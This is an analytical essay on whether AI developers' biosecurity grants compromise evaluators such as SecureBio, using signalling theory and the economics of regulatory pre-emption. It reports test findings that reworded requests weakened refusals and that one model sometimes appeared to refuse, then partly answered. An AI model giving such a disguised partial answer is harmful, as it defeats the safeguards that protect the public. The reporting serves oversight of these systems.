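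Those policies matter more for the evaluation team's own income, because developers often pay for the tests of their models. *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* says that SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts no money for other assessments, and discloses in each public report which applies. It never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers see reports before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove unfavourable findings.

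These rules stop a developer from buying a particular result, but its decision to hire the same evaluator again can still depend on whether it was happy with the work. The developer also chooses which evaluators get access to a model before release. An evaluator that lost this access would lose its most important source of information, even if the developer wasn't paying it.

In other fields, written terms have failed to prevent a change of tone. Bertrand and colleagues describe a $1 million gift, with no conditions attached, from the Coca-Cola Foundation to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the evidence as "unclear". The dentists' motives are unknown, and their view of the science may have changed for other reasons, but the sponsor could benefit without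 anyone breaking a rule.

### The GPT-5.5 assessment

Kaufman's best evidence that the money has not influenced SecureBio comes from April 2026, when its evaluation team was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release and the Foundation was still deciding on the grant. The episode is informative because the team's leaders knew about the application and so had a possible reason to soften their findings. OpenAI also paid SecureBio's costs for the assessment. Kaufman considers this a closer tie than the grant, because no internal division separates the evaluators from the client.

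SecureBio tested two early versions of the model between April 2 and April 9, with the company's separate content filters switched off. The newer version scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 43.8% for o3 a year earlier, and beat every expert who had taken it. Three specialists also spent about 22 hours talking to the two versions and found that they usually recognised dangerous requests and steered towards safer answers, but that rewording a request sometimes weakened a refusal.

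The most critical finding was that the model sometimes appeared to refuse a request and then supplied part of the answer anyway. Kaufman thought this made the safeguards "illusory" on those tests. SecureBio gave a milder, mixed assessment in its published summary. It called the refusals "relatively robust", but said its evaluators were unsure whether a determined user could get round the safeguards and that the model's ability to help experts plan sophisticated work remained a critical concern.

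The finding that Kaufman considered most serious appears in the detailed results but not in the opening summary. This gap matters because Cochrane's evidence shows that sponsored studies' conclusions match their results less often. Here, though, it is weak evidence of leniency. The summary covers many tests, so it has to leave something out, and it does mention other weaknesses in the refusals. Some of the tests also gave too few usable answers to support a firm conclusion.

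OpenAI's safety document *GPT-5.5* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the "strongest set" the company had released to date. This is compatible with SecureBio's findings, because OpenAI was describing the whole system and SecureBio had tested the model without its filters.

A second assessment, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, contains a more clearly unfavourable number. Published before SecureBio announced the grant, it reported that OpenAI's next model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts after its limited release, while the best models refused over 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore failed to refuse 34% of these prompts, more than three times the best models' share, though it also answered 99% of harmless ones. The report gave the comparison with better models in the same paragraph, so readers could easily see that OpenAI was behind. But the figure comes near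 the end, after opening paragraphs about the model's abilities, and the report closes by thanking OpenAI for the opportunity to test.

### What one critical report can prove

The GPT-5.5 assessment is good evidence against the crudest accusation, that SecureBio would hide bad news to protect a grant. It is much weaker evidence against a slight bias in the developer's favour, because a slightly generous evaluator would have published nearly the same report. The example below illustrates this difference with invented numbers. An observer initially considers three descriptions of an evaluator equally likely, then sees it publish criticism of a company while money is pending.

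| Description of the evaluator | Chance that it publishes the criticism | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0.90 | 33% | 49% |
| Slightly generous | 0.85 | 33% | 46% |
| Willing to hide bad news | 0.10 | 33% | 5% |

Each figure in the last column is the chance of publication divided by the sum of all three chances, 1.85. The observer can nearly discard the idea that the evaluator hides bad news. The other two descriptions remain almost equally likely. The observer's belief that the evaluator is slightly generous rises from 33% to 46%, because it gains part of the probability lost by the idea that the evaluator hides bad news.

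Publishing was also in SecureBio's own interest. Governments hire it because they trust its judgment, and it could lose those contracts if a cover-up became public. An organisation that knows outsiders are watching for favouritism may even be too harsh. Kaufman acknowledged this when he asked readers to point out anything unfairly positive about OpenAI or Anthropic, or anything unfairly negative that came from overcorrecting.

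The OpenAI Foundation's approval of the SecureBio grant is also some evidence, because it came after the evaluation team had criticised an OpenAI model. By contrast, Abdalla and Abdalla report that Imperial Tobacco stopped funding an annual law conference at the University of Toronto after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The approval counts a little in the Foundation's favour, though punishing a critic in public would have looked bad.

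### How evaluators might drift

Kaufman thinks the real danger is "a subtle drift towards being more generous". He does not expect anyone to ask SecureBio for a favour. He also worries that OpenAI could use the grant as political cover. He has promised to speak out publicly if anyone uses the detection money to put pressure on the evaluation team, and to resign if necessary. This promise deals well with open pressure but not with gradual drift, because there would be no clear moment at which to resign.

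An evaluator could drift towards leniency through a series of defensible choices. It has to decide whether a borderline answer counts as dangerous, which results belong in the summary and whether a weakness is "notable" or "serious". It could describe GPT-5.6 Sol's 66% refusal rate as "refused most high-risk prompts" or "failed to refuse about a third of high-risk prompts", and both would be true. If it chose the kinder wording slightly more often each year, no single report would be wrong, and its staff might not notice the change because each report would seem consistent with the one before.

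Kaufman has the same concern about donations from Anthropic employees, because SecureBio evaluates Anthropic's models too. These gifts are private decisions by people who may simply care about pandemics, and they are harder to track than corporate grants because they do not appear in any company's accounts. Bertrand and colleagues had to leave large gifts by executives out of their study because they could not trace them. Comparing developers only by their announced grants would therefore make OpenAI's ties to SecureBio look stronger than Anthropic's, even if the two were similar.

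Standard tests leave less room for leniency because evaluators put the same questions to every developer's model. SecureBio's refusal test, BioTIER, has 542 prompts, which specialists sorted in advance into those a model should refuse and those it should answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports an almost 30% increase in refusals by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro after Google changed its safeguards. Readers can compare such figures across companies without relying on anyone's descriptions. But somebody still has to choose the prompts, judge partial refusals and decide when to publish.

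Outsiders could also look for a pattern across many reports, but they would need far more reports than exist. Suppose funding affected AI evaluations as much as Cochrane found it affected the conclusions of drug studies, raising the share of favourable verdicts from an assumed 50% to 67%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 130 paid-for reports and 130 others. SecureBio says it has done "several" pre-release assessments. A bias that large could therefore continue for many years before anyone could show it statistically, so the lack of statistical evidence of bias is little evidence that SecureBio is impartial.

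Other evaluators have also written rules. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports clear conflict-of-interest policies and calls for modelling AI evaluation on larger, well-established industries. Drug testing is one such industry, and company-funded drug studies still favoured their sponsors despite decades of experience and detailed standards. Disclosure and good methods are worth having, but the medical evidence suggests they will not be enough.

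### Choosing agreeable groups

A funder can also gain influence by giving money to groups that already agree with it, without changing what any of them think. This is the more innocent of the two explanations that Bertrand and colleagues consider, and it cannot be detected from an individual recipient's conduct.

Suppose that ten small groups study AI and biology, with two staff each. Five prioritise early detection and DNA screening, and five prioritise limits on AI models. A developer then pays for ten more posts, all in the first five groups, which now have twenty staff while the others still have ten. An official who consults a specialist at random will hear the case for limits a third of the time, down from half. An audit of any one group would not reveal this shift, because nobody has changed their mind and no contract contains an improper term.

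According to Abdalla and Abdalla, the tobacco industry's lawyers looked for academics whose work could shift the blame for lung cancer, and the industry paid for research into whether keeping pet birds was a cause. Some of these scientists may have believed in their work and done it well. Only internal documents released in court cases revealed that the industry had chosen them for their usefulness. No comparable documents exist for AI developers, and the comparison is limited because cigarettes offer nothing like the medical benefits that AI might bring.

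The OpenAI Foundation chose SecureBio at least partly for its existing views. Zaremba wants defences that work against any pathogen, and SecureBio was already developing one with money from Coefficient Giving. The grant therefore expanded SecureBio's existing detection work, which places no restrictions on OpenAI's models. If the pilot succeeds, governments will have a stronger case for funding the same approach.

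SecureBio would be an odd choice for a funder that wanted agreeable experts. It had already recommended that public models withhold expert guidance on the most dangerous laboratory methods. Its evaluation team was also growing fast before the grant, and had tripled its headcount in 2025, according to Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*. Such a funder could have found a detection group that did not test AI models. The Foundation's full list of recipients would be a better test of whether it selects agreeable experts. If nobody on it argued for binding limits on models, that would be stronger evidence than any single grant, but the Foundation has not published a full list.

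Selection could affect model testing even if every evaluator were honest. If five evaluators independently test a borderline model and each has an even chance of judging it acceptable, the chance that at least one approves is about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). The company could then quote an approving report and leave out the others, or give the evaluator who approved early access to the next model. SecureBio reduces the risk of selective quotation by publishing its own reports or statements alongside the company's where it considers disclosure appropriate. Favouring evaluators who approve is harder to prevent because the company decides whom to invite.

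### Groups that left or refused

Access Now, a human rights organisation, left the Partnership on AI (PAI), a body that Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon had helped to found. Abdalla and Abdalla quote its explanation that it "did not find that PAI influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now was leaving a partnership rather than refusing a grant, and its departure had nothing to do with biology. In a different case, utility companies gave money to local chapters of the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, and then asked them to support energy rules that favoured fossil fuels. The practice became common enough that the national office published a paper denouncing it.

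SecureBio declines payment for some of its assessments. Comparing its paid and unpaid reports could eventually show whether it treats developers differently when they pay, but it will be a long time before there are enough reports for a reliable answer. Public refusals of biosecurity grants are harder to find, because an organisation that turns down an offer has little to gain by announcing it, and one that never applies leaves no record. The known cases will therefore tend to make biosecurity groups look more willing to take developers' money than they are.

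If the strictest organisations are the most likely to refuse developers' money, refusal also means that developers fund the lenient ones, even if they offered money to everyone. The strict organisations' budgets then stay small while the lenient ones hire staff. SecureBio's critics would need to consider this before advising it to return the grant, because an evaluator with weaker rules might take its place.

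Refusing money would not make an evaluator independent of the companies either. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that critical research on large technology companies is nearly impossible without access to systems that the companies keep secret. They suggest that laws could force companies to open those systems to unaffiliated academics. OpenAI gave SecureBio permission to test GPT-5.5 for eight days before its release. Without a law requiring access, SecureBio would need such permission even if it declined every fee and grant.

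## Is paying for biosecurity a credible sign of responsibility?

An AI developer may look responsible if it lets outsiders criticise its model before release or pays for outbreak detection. Whether either act should make people trust the developer more depends on how much a company that did not care about biological harm would have lost by doing the same. The economist Michael Spence developed this reasoning in the 1970s for job applicants, and with some changes it also applies to companies.

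### Spence's signalling model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. In the paper's example, some applicants produce work worth 1 and others produce work worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 in money and effort and the more productive ones half as much, and it does not make anyone better at the job.

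Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant who studied would net 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without studying. A more productive applicant who studied would net 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 available without studying. Only the more productive applicants study, so the employer's belief about education is correct.

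Any requirement between 1 and 2 units has this effect. If the employer asked for only 0.8 units, the less productive applicants would study too, because 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, which is more than 1. The employer then couldn't tell from applicants' education who was more productive.

A signal therefore works only if faking it costs sufficiently more than sending it honestly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), which explains why Spence shared that year's Nobel prize in economics, extends the idea to companies. Managers may pay dividends, despite the extra tax on them, to convince investors that a company is profitable.

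### A grant as a signal

The same arithmetic applies to a biosecurity grant. Here a responsible company is one that counts a reduction in biological harm as a benefit even if nobody notices its part in it, and an irresponsible company puts no value on it. The reward is whatever a company gains when people believe it is responsible, such as customers, recruits or gentler rules. The grant separates the two types of company if:

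net cost to a responsible company < reward < net cost to an irresponsible company

Suppose a grant costs 20, and a responsible company values the result at 15 while an irresponsible one values it at nothing. The net cost is then 5 for the responsible company and 20 for the irresponsible one. If the reward for giving is 10, the responsible company gains 5 by giving and the irresponsible one would lose 10, so only the responsible company gives. If the reward is 100, the responsible company gains 95 and the irresponsible one gains 80, so both give. An observer then can't tell from the grant which kind of company made it, and should trust the donor exactly as much as before.

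A larger grant could again distinguish the responsible company from the irresponsible one. If the responsible company always valued the result at three quarters of the cost, a grant of between 100 and 400 would be worthwhile for it but too expensive for the irresponsible company. In practice, useful projects might run out before the grant was large enough, and the responsible company would then value the last of the money less.

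Nobody outside the companies knows how much they gain from funding biosecurity, but the gain would not need to be large. The OpenAI Foundation's grant to SecureBio is only about 0.013% of its stake in OpenAI, so a rise of that size in the stake's value would repay the grant. An entirely self-interested owner could therefore afford the same grant, though this does not show that the Foundation expects such a rise. The same grant would be stronger evidence of responsibility if it came from a small company with little public reputation to gain.

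### Cash, credits and publicity

Credits are a weaker signal than cash with the same face value, because an irresponsible company can supply them cheaply. At the moderate estimate used earlier for the British laboratory, credits with a face value of 20 cost the developer 6.4. A reward of 10 separated the companies when they gave cash, but would now lead both to give. The gift would still be some evidence of responsibility if the reward were below 6.4, or if the developer had no spare computing.

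Giving research agencies free access to GPT-Rosalind may also win OpenAI future business, since an agency that builds its work around the model may later pay for it. OpenAI would earn the same from that sale whether or not it cares about pandemics. It also owns shares in Red Queen Bio and Valthos, which an investor with no interest in biosecurity might buy for profit.

Publicizing a grant costs responsible and irresponsible companies about the same, and the more praise a company expects, the more attractive the grant becomes to one that wants only praise. A company needs some publicity to signal responsibility, but a grant that it kept quiet and outsiders discovered later would be better evidence of concern, because the company had expected little reward. But secrecy can hide an attempt to buy influence, as Monsanto's use of unnamed defenders showed, so a quiet grant is reassuring only if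 the recipient had no sway over the company's regulators.

### Acts that cost a developer more

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies signalling theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or financial harm. The table gives biosecurity examples for each of the report's four kinds of cost.

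| Kind of cost | Meaning | Example in biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise that is embarrassing to break | A safety framework's promise to hold back a dangerous model |
| Sunk costs | A price built in from the start | A cash grant, once paid |
| Instalment costs | A price that falls due in the future | Yearly funding for outside tests |
| Reducible costs | A price paid up front that later gains can offset | Model credits that bring in customers |

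A public promise constrains a company only if breaking it does the company some harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), a digital rights nonprofit, cites a report in the newsletter Transformer that Google had broken a 2023 promise to publish reports on all its significant new public models. CDT argues that the temptation to break such promises may grow as models become more capable. If a model earns more, a company loses more by delaying it to meet a transparency commitment. A promise that was cheap to keep in 2023 may therefore not predict what the company will do once keeping it becomes expensive.

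Delaying a release can cost a developer far more than making a grant. CSET compared Anthropic's decision to hold back its Claude chatbot with the safety document OpenAI published alongside GPT-4, and treated the delay as the more successful signal. More recently, Anthropic published a 244-page safety document for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, without releasing the model to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic had judged the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for broad release and gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences first.

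When Anthropic limited Mythos to partners, it gave up sales to the general public that an irresponsible company would have wanted. But announcing that a model is too powerful to sell also advertises its abilities, and the partners may become customers. If Anthropic lacked the chips to serve everyone, it also gave up fewer sales than outsiders might suppose. Mythos is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for cybersecurity, but weaker evidence that it would do the same for biosecurity. When developers added biological safeguards in 2025, they still released the models.

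A developer that refuses questions about biology can lose legitimate customers. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, says that the information needed to make a biological weapon also helps scientists make an antidote or a vaccine. Her remarks appear in OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, a summary of a 2026 press report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were strengthening biological tests and access controls. A company that refuses more of the dangerous requests will usually also refuse some vaccine researchers.

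Outsiders can measure refusals more easily than motives. SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that OpenAI turned away few people with harmless questions but accepted more risk than its most cautious competitors. Even a high refusal rate would not prove concern about biosecurity, because a company might refuse biology questions to avoid lawsuits or to sell approved scientists a separate service.

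Paying for hostile tests, in which outsiders try to get round a model's safeguards, has an advantage over giving grants because the tests are riskier for a careless company than for a careful one. Weak safeguards make a bad result more likely, just as education is a greater burden for the less productive applicants in Spence's model. This works only if the company agrees beforehand that the testers can publish. If it can bury a bad result, either type of company stands to lose little more than the fee.

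OpenAI's dealings with SecureBio in 2026 come close to meeting this condition. OpenAI had no power to remove unfavourable findings from the GPT-5.5 assessment it paid for, and it let the group test its next model despite the criticism. That is better evidence of responsibility than a grant of the same size. The arrangement also has commercial uses, since a company would rather hear about a flaw privately from a contractor than read about it in the press, and California now requires large developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators.

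The next table compares these acts with the grant on the same scale, using invented figures. In this example, holding back a model loses 300 in profit, and a responsible company values the harm avoided at 250. Refusals lose 150 in profit, and a responsible company values the harm avoided at 90. The hostile test costs 2, and a published failure does 200 of damage. The responsible company has a 10% chance of failing the test, and the irresponsible one has a 70% chance.

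| Act | Net cost to a responsible company | Net cost to an irresponsible company | Who does it for a reward of 10? | Who does it for a reward of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant of 20 | 5 | 20 | Responsible only | Both |
| Credits with a face value of 20 | −8.6 | 6.4 | Both | Both |
| Holding back a model | 50 | 300 | Neither | Responsible only |
| Refusing risky biology questions | 60 | 150 | Neither | Responsible only |
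| Hostile test with published results | 22 | 142 | Neither | Responsible only |

The grant is informative when the reward is small, and the costlier acts are informative when it is large. Commercial motives can make these acts uninformative. If the company recovered 100 of its lost biology sales by charging approved scientists for access, refusing risky questions would cost an irresponsible company only 50, so for a reward of 100 both responsible and irresponsible companies would refuse. An observer needs to know roughly what the company would otherwise have earned to interpret any of these acts. CSET warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments, and that officials may misread signals if they cannot assess the technology.

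A company can also have good intentions and a dangerous model. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants developers to be able to show that a system, or the organisation behind it, is "not a significant danger to third parties". In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, he argues that this would benefit governments and competitors as well as the developers. A hostile test provides some evidence that a system is not dangerous because it examines the model, but a grant for wastewater sampling provides almost none, even if the donor's concern is sincere.

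### Goodwill as insurance

Critics suspect that companies give to charity partly so that people will judge them less harshly when something goes wrong. If goodwill works like insurance, a company with a record of good works should lose less value when it faces legal or regulatory action. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) tested this in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value* with an event study, which compares a company's share price after some news with the price expected from its usual relationship to the market. They examined 178 legal or regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003.

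The study found this benefit for activities aimed at society at large or at groups with no direct business relationship with the company, but not for activities aimed at trading partners. A grant to detect epidemics is the first kind of activity, so the study supports the suspicion that biosecurity giving could reduce the damage from a later scandal.

The study is limited evidence about AI developers. Companies that choose to do more good works may also be better managed, which could itself reassure investors. Share prices reflect what investors expect, not whether the company deserved its goodwill. The events were ordinary legal troubles from before modern AI, and a biological disaster involving a chatbot might be so serious that earlier charity would not help. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when it invested in Red Queen Bio or launched Rosalind Biodefense, so nobody could repeat the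 test on those announcements.

If goodwill works as insurance, it may appeal most to careless companies. Suppose a strong charitable record would reduce a $500 billion company's losses in a scandal by 0.5% of its value, or $2.5 billion. The expected saving would be $50 million for a careful company with a 2% chance of a scandal and $250 million for a careless one with a 10% chance. A charitable programme costing $100 million would then pay for itself only at the careless company. The careful company would still run it if it valued the results at more than $50 million, but the insurance gives it less incentive than the careless company, and the spending is a useful signal of responsibility only if careful companies have more incentive to do it.

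American oil companies seem to fit this pattern. *Winning us with trifles* (Luo, Kaul and Seo, 2018) modelled charity as reputation insurance and tested the model's predictions on the US petroleum industry. Donations did bring insurance-like benefits, but companies that gave more also had more oil spills afterwards. Companies may donate more when they expect trouble, or take less care when they already have plenty of goodwill. Either explanation would worry a regulator, but the association alone does not prove that donations cause spills. A similar study of AI would have only five large developers to compare and no long record of biological accidents.

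Charitable giving is associated with better conduct in some markets. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2011) compared matched listings that eBay sellers offered with and without a donation to charity. Buyers responded well to the donations, particularly from new sellers with little history to judge by. Sellers who gave more also received fewer complaints.

eBay may differ from the oil industry because its customers find out sooner whether a seller is honest. A buyer knows within days whether the goods are as described and can complain, so a dishonest seller gets little lasting benefit from a charitable image. An oil company may go years without a spill, and an AI developer's safeguards may never face a real attacker, so biosecurity giving looks more like the oil case in this respect. The eBay result also suggests that donations matter less once people have better evidence, so published safety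 tests should reduce what a developer can gain from its grants.

### Valuable work from an uninformative gift

Defenders can accept all of this and still support the spending, because Spence's model leaves out what the money buys. Education in his example is useful only as a signal, so the effort is wasted if everyone studies. A biosecurity grant may pay for faster detection whoever gives it. In the grant example, a reward of 10 produces one grant and lets the public tell which company is responsible, while a reward of 100 produces two grants but no way to tell. The public may be better off with the two grants, provided nobody treats them as proof that the donors' models are safe.

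This reply is strong in SecureBio's case because its laboratory lacked money for supplies. It is weaker if a company can use the gift to avoid more expensive precautions, because the public could then lose a safeguard in exchange for a detector.

Refusing to give donors any credit would also discourage some of them from giving. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a version of Spence's market in which employers expect education to reveal nothing. They pay everyone the average wage, so nobody studies, and employers never see evidence that could change their minds. If the public treated every biosecurity grant as propaganda, the reward for giving would fall towards zero. The responsible company in the example would lose 5 by giving, and would stop. Only donors who valued the results at more than the full cost would continue.

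## Does the spending take pressure off developers?

Paying for an outbreak detector does not make a developer's own models safer, and it could leave them less safe. Voters and officials may see less need for binding rules if developers already seem to be dealing with the problem, an effect known as pre-emption. Developers may also relax their safeguards if they expect better public defences to limit the damage. This is called risk compensation, and it could happen even if nobody outside the company had heard of the grant.

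### How voluntary action can pre-empt rules

People who want a new rule have to organise and lobby for it, which takes money and time. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can exploit that cost. A company that voluntarily does enough of what its critics want can make their campaign not worth the trouble. In ordinary markets, an established firm discourages a newcomer by making entry less profitable. Here the company discourages its opponents by leaving them better off. In simplified form, people campaign only if:

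value of the rule − value of the voluntary measures > cost of campaigning

Suppose a rule is worth 100 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 30. Voluntary measures worth 70 are then enough to stop the campaign, because winning the rule would also leave the public with 70 after costs. The public is no worse off, and the company avoids the more expensive rule. But if the measures appear to be worth 70 and are really worth 20, the public gives up 50 without knowing it.

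Maxwell and colleagues tested part of this theory on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a sign of how likely regulation was, and found that companies cut their releases when the threat grew. This is evidence that companies act to prevent rules, but not that the rules would otherwise have passed. The companies also cut the same pollution that a rule would have limited, whereas a grant for wastewater sampling does nothing that a rule on AI models would require.

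A grant can still legitimately weaken the case for a rule by reducing the harm the rule would prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI-assisted outbreak has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do £100 billion of damage, an expected loss of £1 billion a year. A rule that cut the chance by 40% would save £400 million a year. If a grant-funded detector reduced the damage by a quarter, the same rule would save only £300 million. A rule costing £350 million a year would therefore be worthwhile without the detector but not with it. SecureBio's grant pays for a pilot, however, so an official who dropped the rule as if a national system were already in place would be acting too soon.

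Experiments suggest that voluntary efforts by companies do reduce support for regulation. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) asked voters, activists and government officials about strict environmental laws, then told them about companies' voluntary efforts and asked again. Even modest efforts reduced support for strict laws in all three groups.

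The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each one did. Malhotra (2019) gives the example of plastic packaging, where the weaker voluntary standard was 30% recycled content and the stronger one 70%. In simulations based on some of the results, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing. That fell to 4% when the whole industry adopted a strong standard and to 16% when it adopted a weak one, so a weak standard had about four fifths of the effect of a strong one.

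These experiments concerned companies restraining their own behaviour, so they are a better guide to the effects of safety frameworks than to those of grants. They also measured opinions just after people had read about the voluntary efforts, when the effect was probably strongest. If the findings carry over to grants, joint projects such as the AI Safety Fund should worry critics more than a grant from a single company, because officials could take them as a sign that the whole industry is acting.

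Voluntary action can also increase pressure for regulation. Two studies described in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that announced changes in corporate practice can increase public support for a law requiring the same thing, depending on people's political views, possibly because the announcement draws attention to the problem. California's SB 53 later made the companies' voluntary safety frameworks compulsory. But it was much milder than the vetoed SB 1047, so the frameworks may have influenced how strict the law was without preventing it.

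### What corporate charity does in Congress

A company can also use charity to please particular politicians. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, looked for this in the grants of 324 foundations linked to large American companies from 1998 to 2014. They used lobbying disclosures to identify the issues each company cared about most, then counted how many of those issues were covered by the committees of each member of the House of Representatives. They then checked whether the company's foundation gave more to charities in a member's district when that count rose.

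Legislators move between committees, so the economists could compare the same foundation and district at different times. A bank might give to New York charities because its staff live there, and New York's representatives might want seats on the finance committee for the same reason, but neither motive changes much from one Congress to the next. In one case they describe, the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 in 2010 to a charity named after Representative Joe Baca, who sat on the Financial Services Committee while Walmart was in dispute with Visa and Mastercard over card fees.

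The economists compared the foundations' grants with donations from the companies' political action committees (PACs), which give money to candidates. A 10% rise in the issues measure went with about 6.4% more PAC money and 0.4% more charity. If all PAC money is political, dividing the second response by the first gives the share of charity that is political:

0.040 ÷ 0.637 = 6.3%

This small share still amounts to a lot of money, because companies give far more to charity than to candidates. The average foundation gave $21,360 to charities in each district over a two-year Congress, and 6.3% of that is about $1,350, compared with $509 from the average PAC. If the estimate holds for all American corporate giving in 2014, about $1.13 billion of it was politically motivated, roughly 2.5 times what company PACs gave to candidates.

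The 6.3% figure depends on the assumption that a committee seat makes PAC donations and charity more useful to a company by the same proportion. If the effect on PAC donations were twice as large, the political share would be 12.6%. Other versions of the calculation give up to 15.9%. Other findings in the study also suggest that some corporate giving is political. Giving to a district fell for a time after its legislator left office, and a nonprofit with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a comparable nonprofit without one.

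These results may not apply to AI developers. The economists think the gifts work because a legislator can take credit with local voters for something like a youth centre. The link was strongest for education and human services and was not statistically significant for health or the environment. Few voters would give their representative credit for wastewater sequencing. The data end the year before OpenAI was founded, and the study did not measure what companies received in return.

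An average across thousands of grants also doesn't show the motive for any one of them, so it would be wrong to treat 6.3% of SecureBio's $17.2 million, or about $1.1 million, as political. A proper test would check whether biosecurity grants rise in the districts of legislators who join committees that oversee AI. But developers and their foundations have named so few recipients that one coincidence could look like a pattern.

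Bertrand and colleagues found that PAC donations and charity to the same district tended to rise and fall together, so a company that lobbies openly may still be using its grants politically. American companies do not have to disclose who receives their direct gifts, only who receives their foundations' grants. A developer could therefore give model credits to a legislator's favourite charity without leaving the kind of record the study used.

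### Where the developers stood on SB 1047

If biosecurity spending were a substitute for regulation, the developers that spend the most on it should be the most opposed to binding rules. California's SB 1047 is a useful test because it covered testing and safety measures for developers' own models, and all five frontier developers took a position on it within a few weeks.

OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, on August 21, 2024, opposing the bill but supporting federal regulation. OpenAI argued that only a clear federal framework would preserve America's lead over rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft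 and Google had also sent lawmakers long letters, and that opponents warned compliance costs could cripple start-ups.

Anthropic (2024) took a different view in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, sent on the same day as OpenAI's letter. It had earlier offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and they had softened the bill by accepting many, but not all, of its changes. Anthropic now thought that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

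| Company | Position on SB 1047, August 2024 | Main biosecurity commitments |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | AI Safety Fund, start-up shares, Rosalind Biodefense, £100m to the UK lab |
| Anthropic | Thought benefits likely outweighed costs | AI Safety Fund, up to £100m to the UK lab |
| Google | Opposed | AI Safety Fund, research collaboration with the UK lab |
| Microsoft | Opposed | AI Safety Fund |
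| Meta | Opposed | Unknown |

The comparison offers little evidence that spending replaces regulation. Three of the four companies that had backed the AI Safety Fund opposed the bill, but so did Meta, which had not backed the fund. The two companies that later pledged the most to the British lab had taken opposite sides on the bill. Five companies are too few to establish any pattern, and most of the money came after the governor vetoed the bill, so that money cannot explain the veto.

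Staff can also disagree with their company's official position. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta backed SB 1047. Their statement gave a biological example of the severe risks that powerful models might soon pose. At three of the four companies, these employees were publicly disagreeing with their current or former employer about a danger the company said it took seriously.

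### OpenAI's later positions and political money

The table lists OpenAI's biosecurity announcements alongside its later positions on AI law and the political money connected with the company, because OpenAI has the most detailed record of such announcements. The positions and donations from 2025 onwards come from Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections.

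| Date | Biosecurity announcements by OpenAI or its Foundation | Positions on AI law and political money |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Investment in Red Queen Bio; $25bn pledge that includes AI resilience | Leading the Future and its affiliate run a $10m campaign for federal law to override state AI laws |
| Spring 2026 | Rosalind Biodefense | OpenAI supports an Illinois bill shielding AI companies from liability, then drops it and endorses the stricter SB 315 |
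| June 2026 | Biodefence plan; over $130m in resilience grants in preparation | OpenAI suggests SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 as models for federal law |
| Later in 2026 | SecureBio grant; £100m pledge to the UK lab | Earlier endorsements of state laws already public |

Between 2024 and June 2026, OpenAI moved from opposing a state safety law to endorsing one, while its biosecurity announcements became larger and more frequent. A company using grants to avoid binding rules would probably have moved toward opposing such laws. OpenAI had already endorsed SB 315 when the SecureBio grant and the British pledge became public, so it did not need them to avoid that law.

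OpenAI's new support for the three state laws counts against the claim that it wants no rules at all, but it may still want only mild ones. The laws let each developer write its own framework, so a federal law modelled on them would suit a company that already has one. If that law also barred states from going further, it would protect developers from stricter state laws. Transformer reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calls the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that state laws set the pattern for a national one.

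Pressure from OpenAI's own staff may also explain why the company dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill. Transformer reports that employees were disappointed by that support and raised concerns with Lehane at a tense meeting in May 2026. OpenAI withdrew it within weeks. The Foundation's $25 billion pledge was seven months old by then and had not stopped these employees from complaining.

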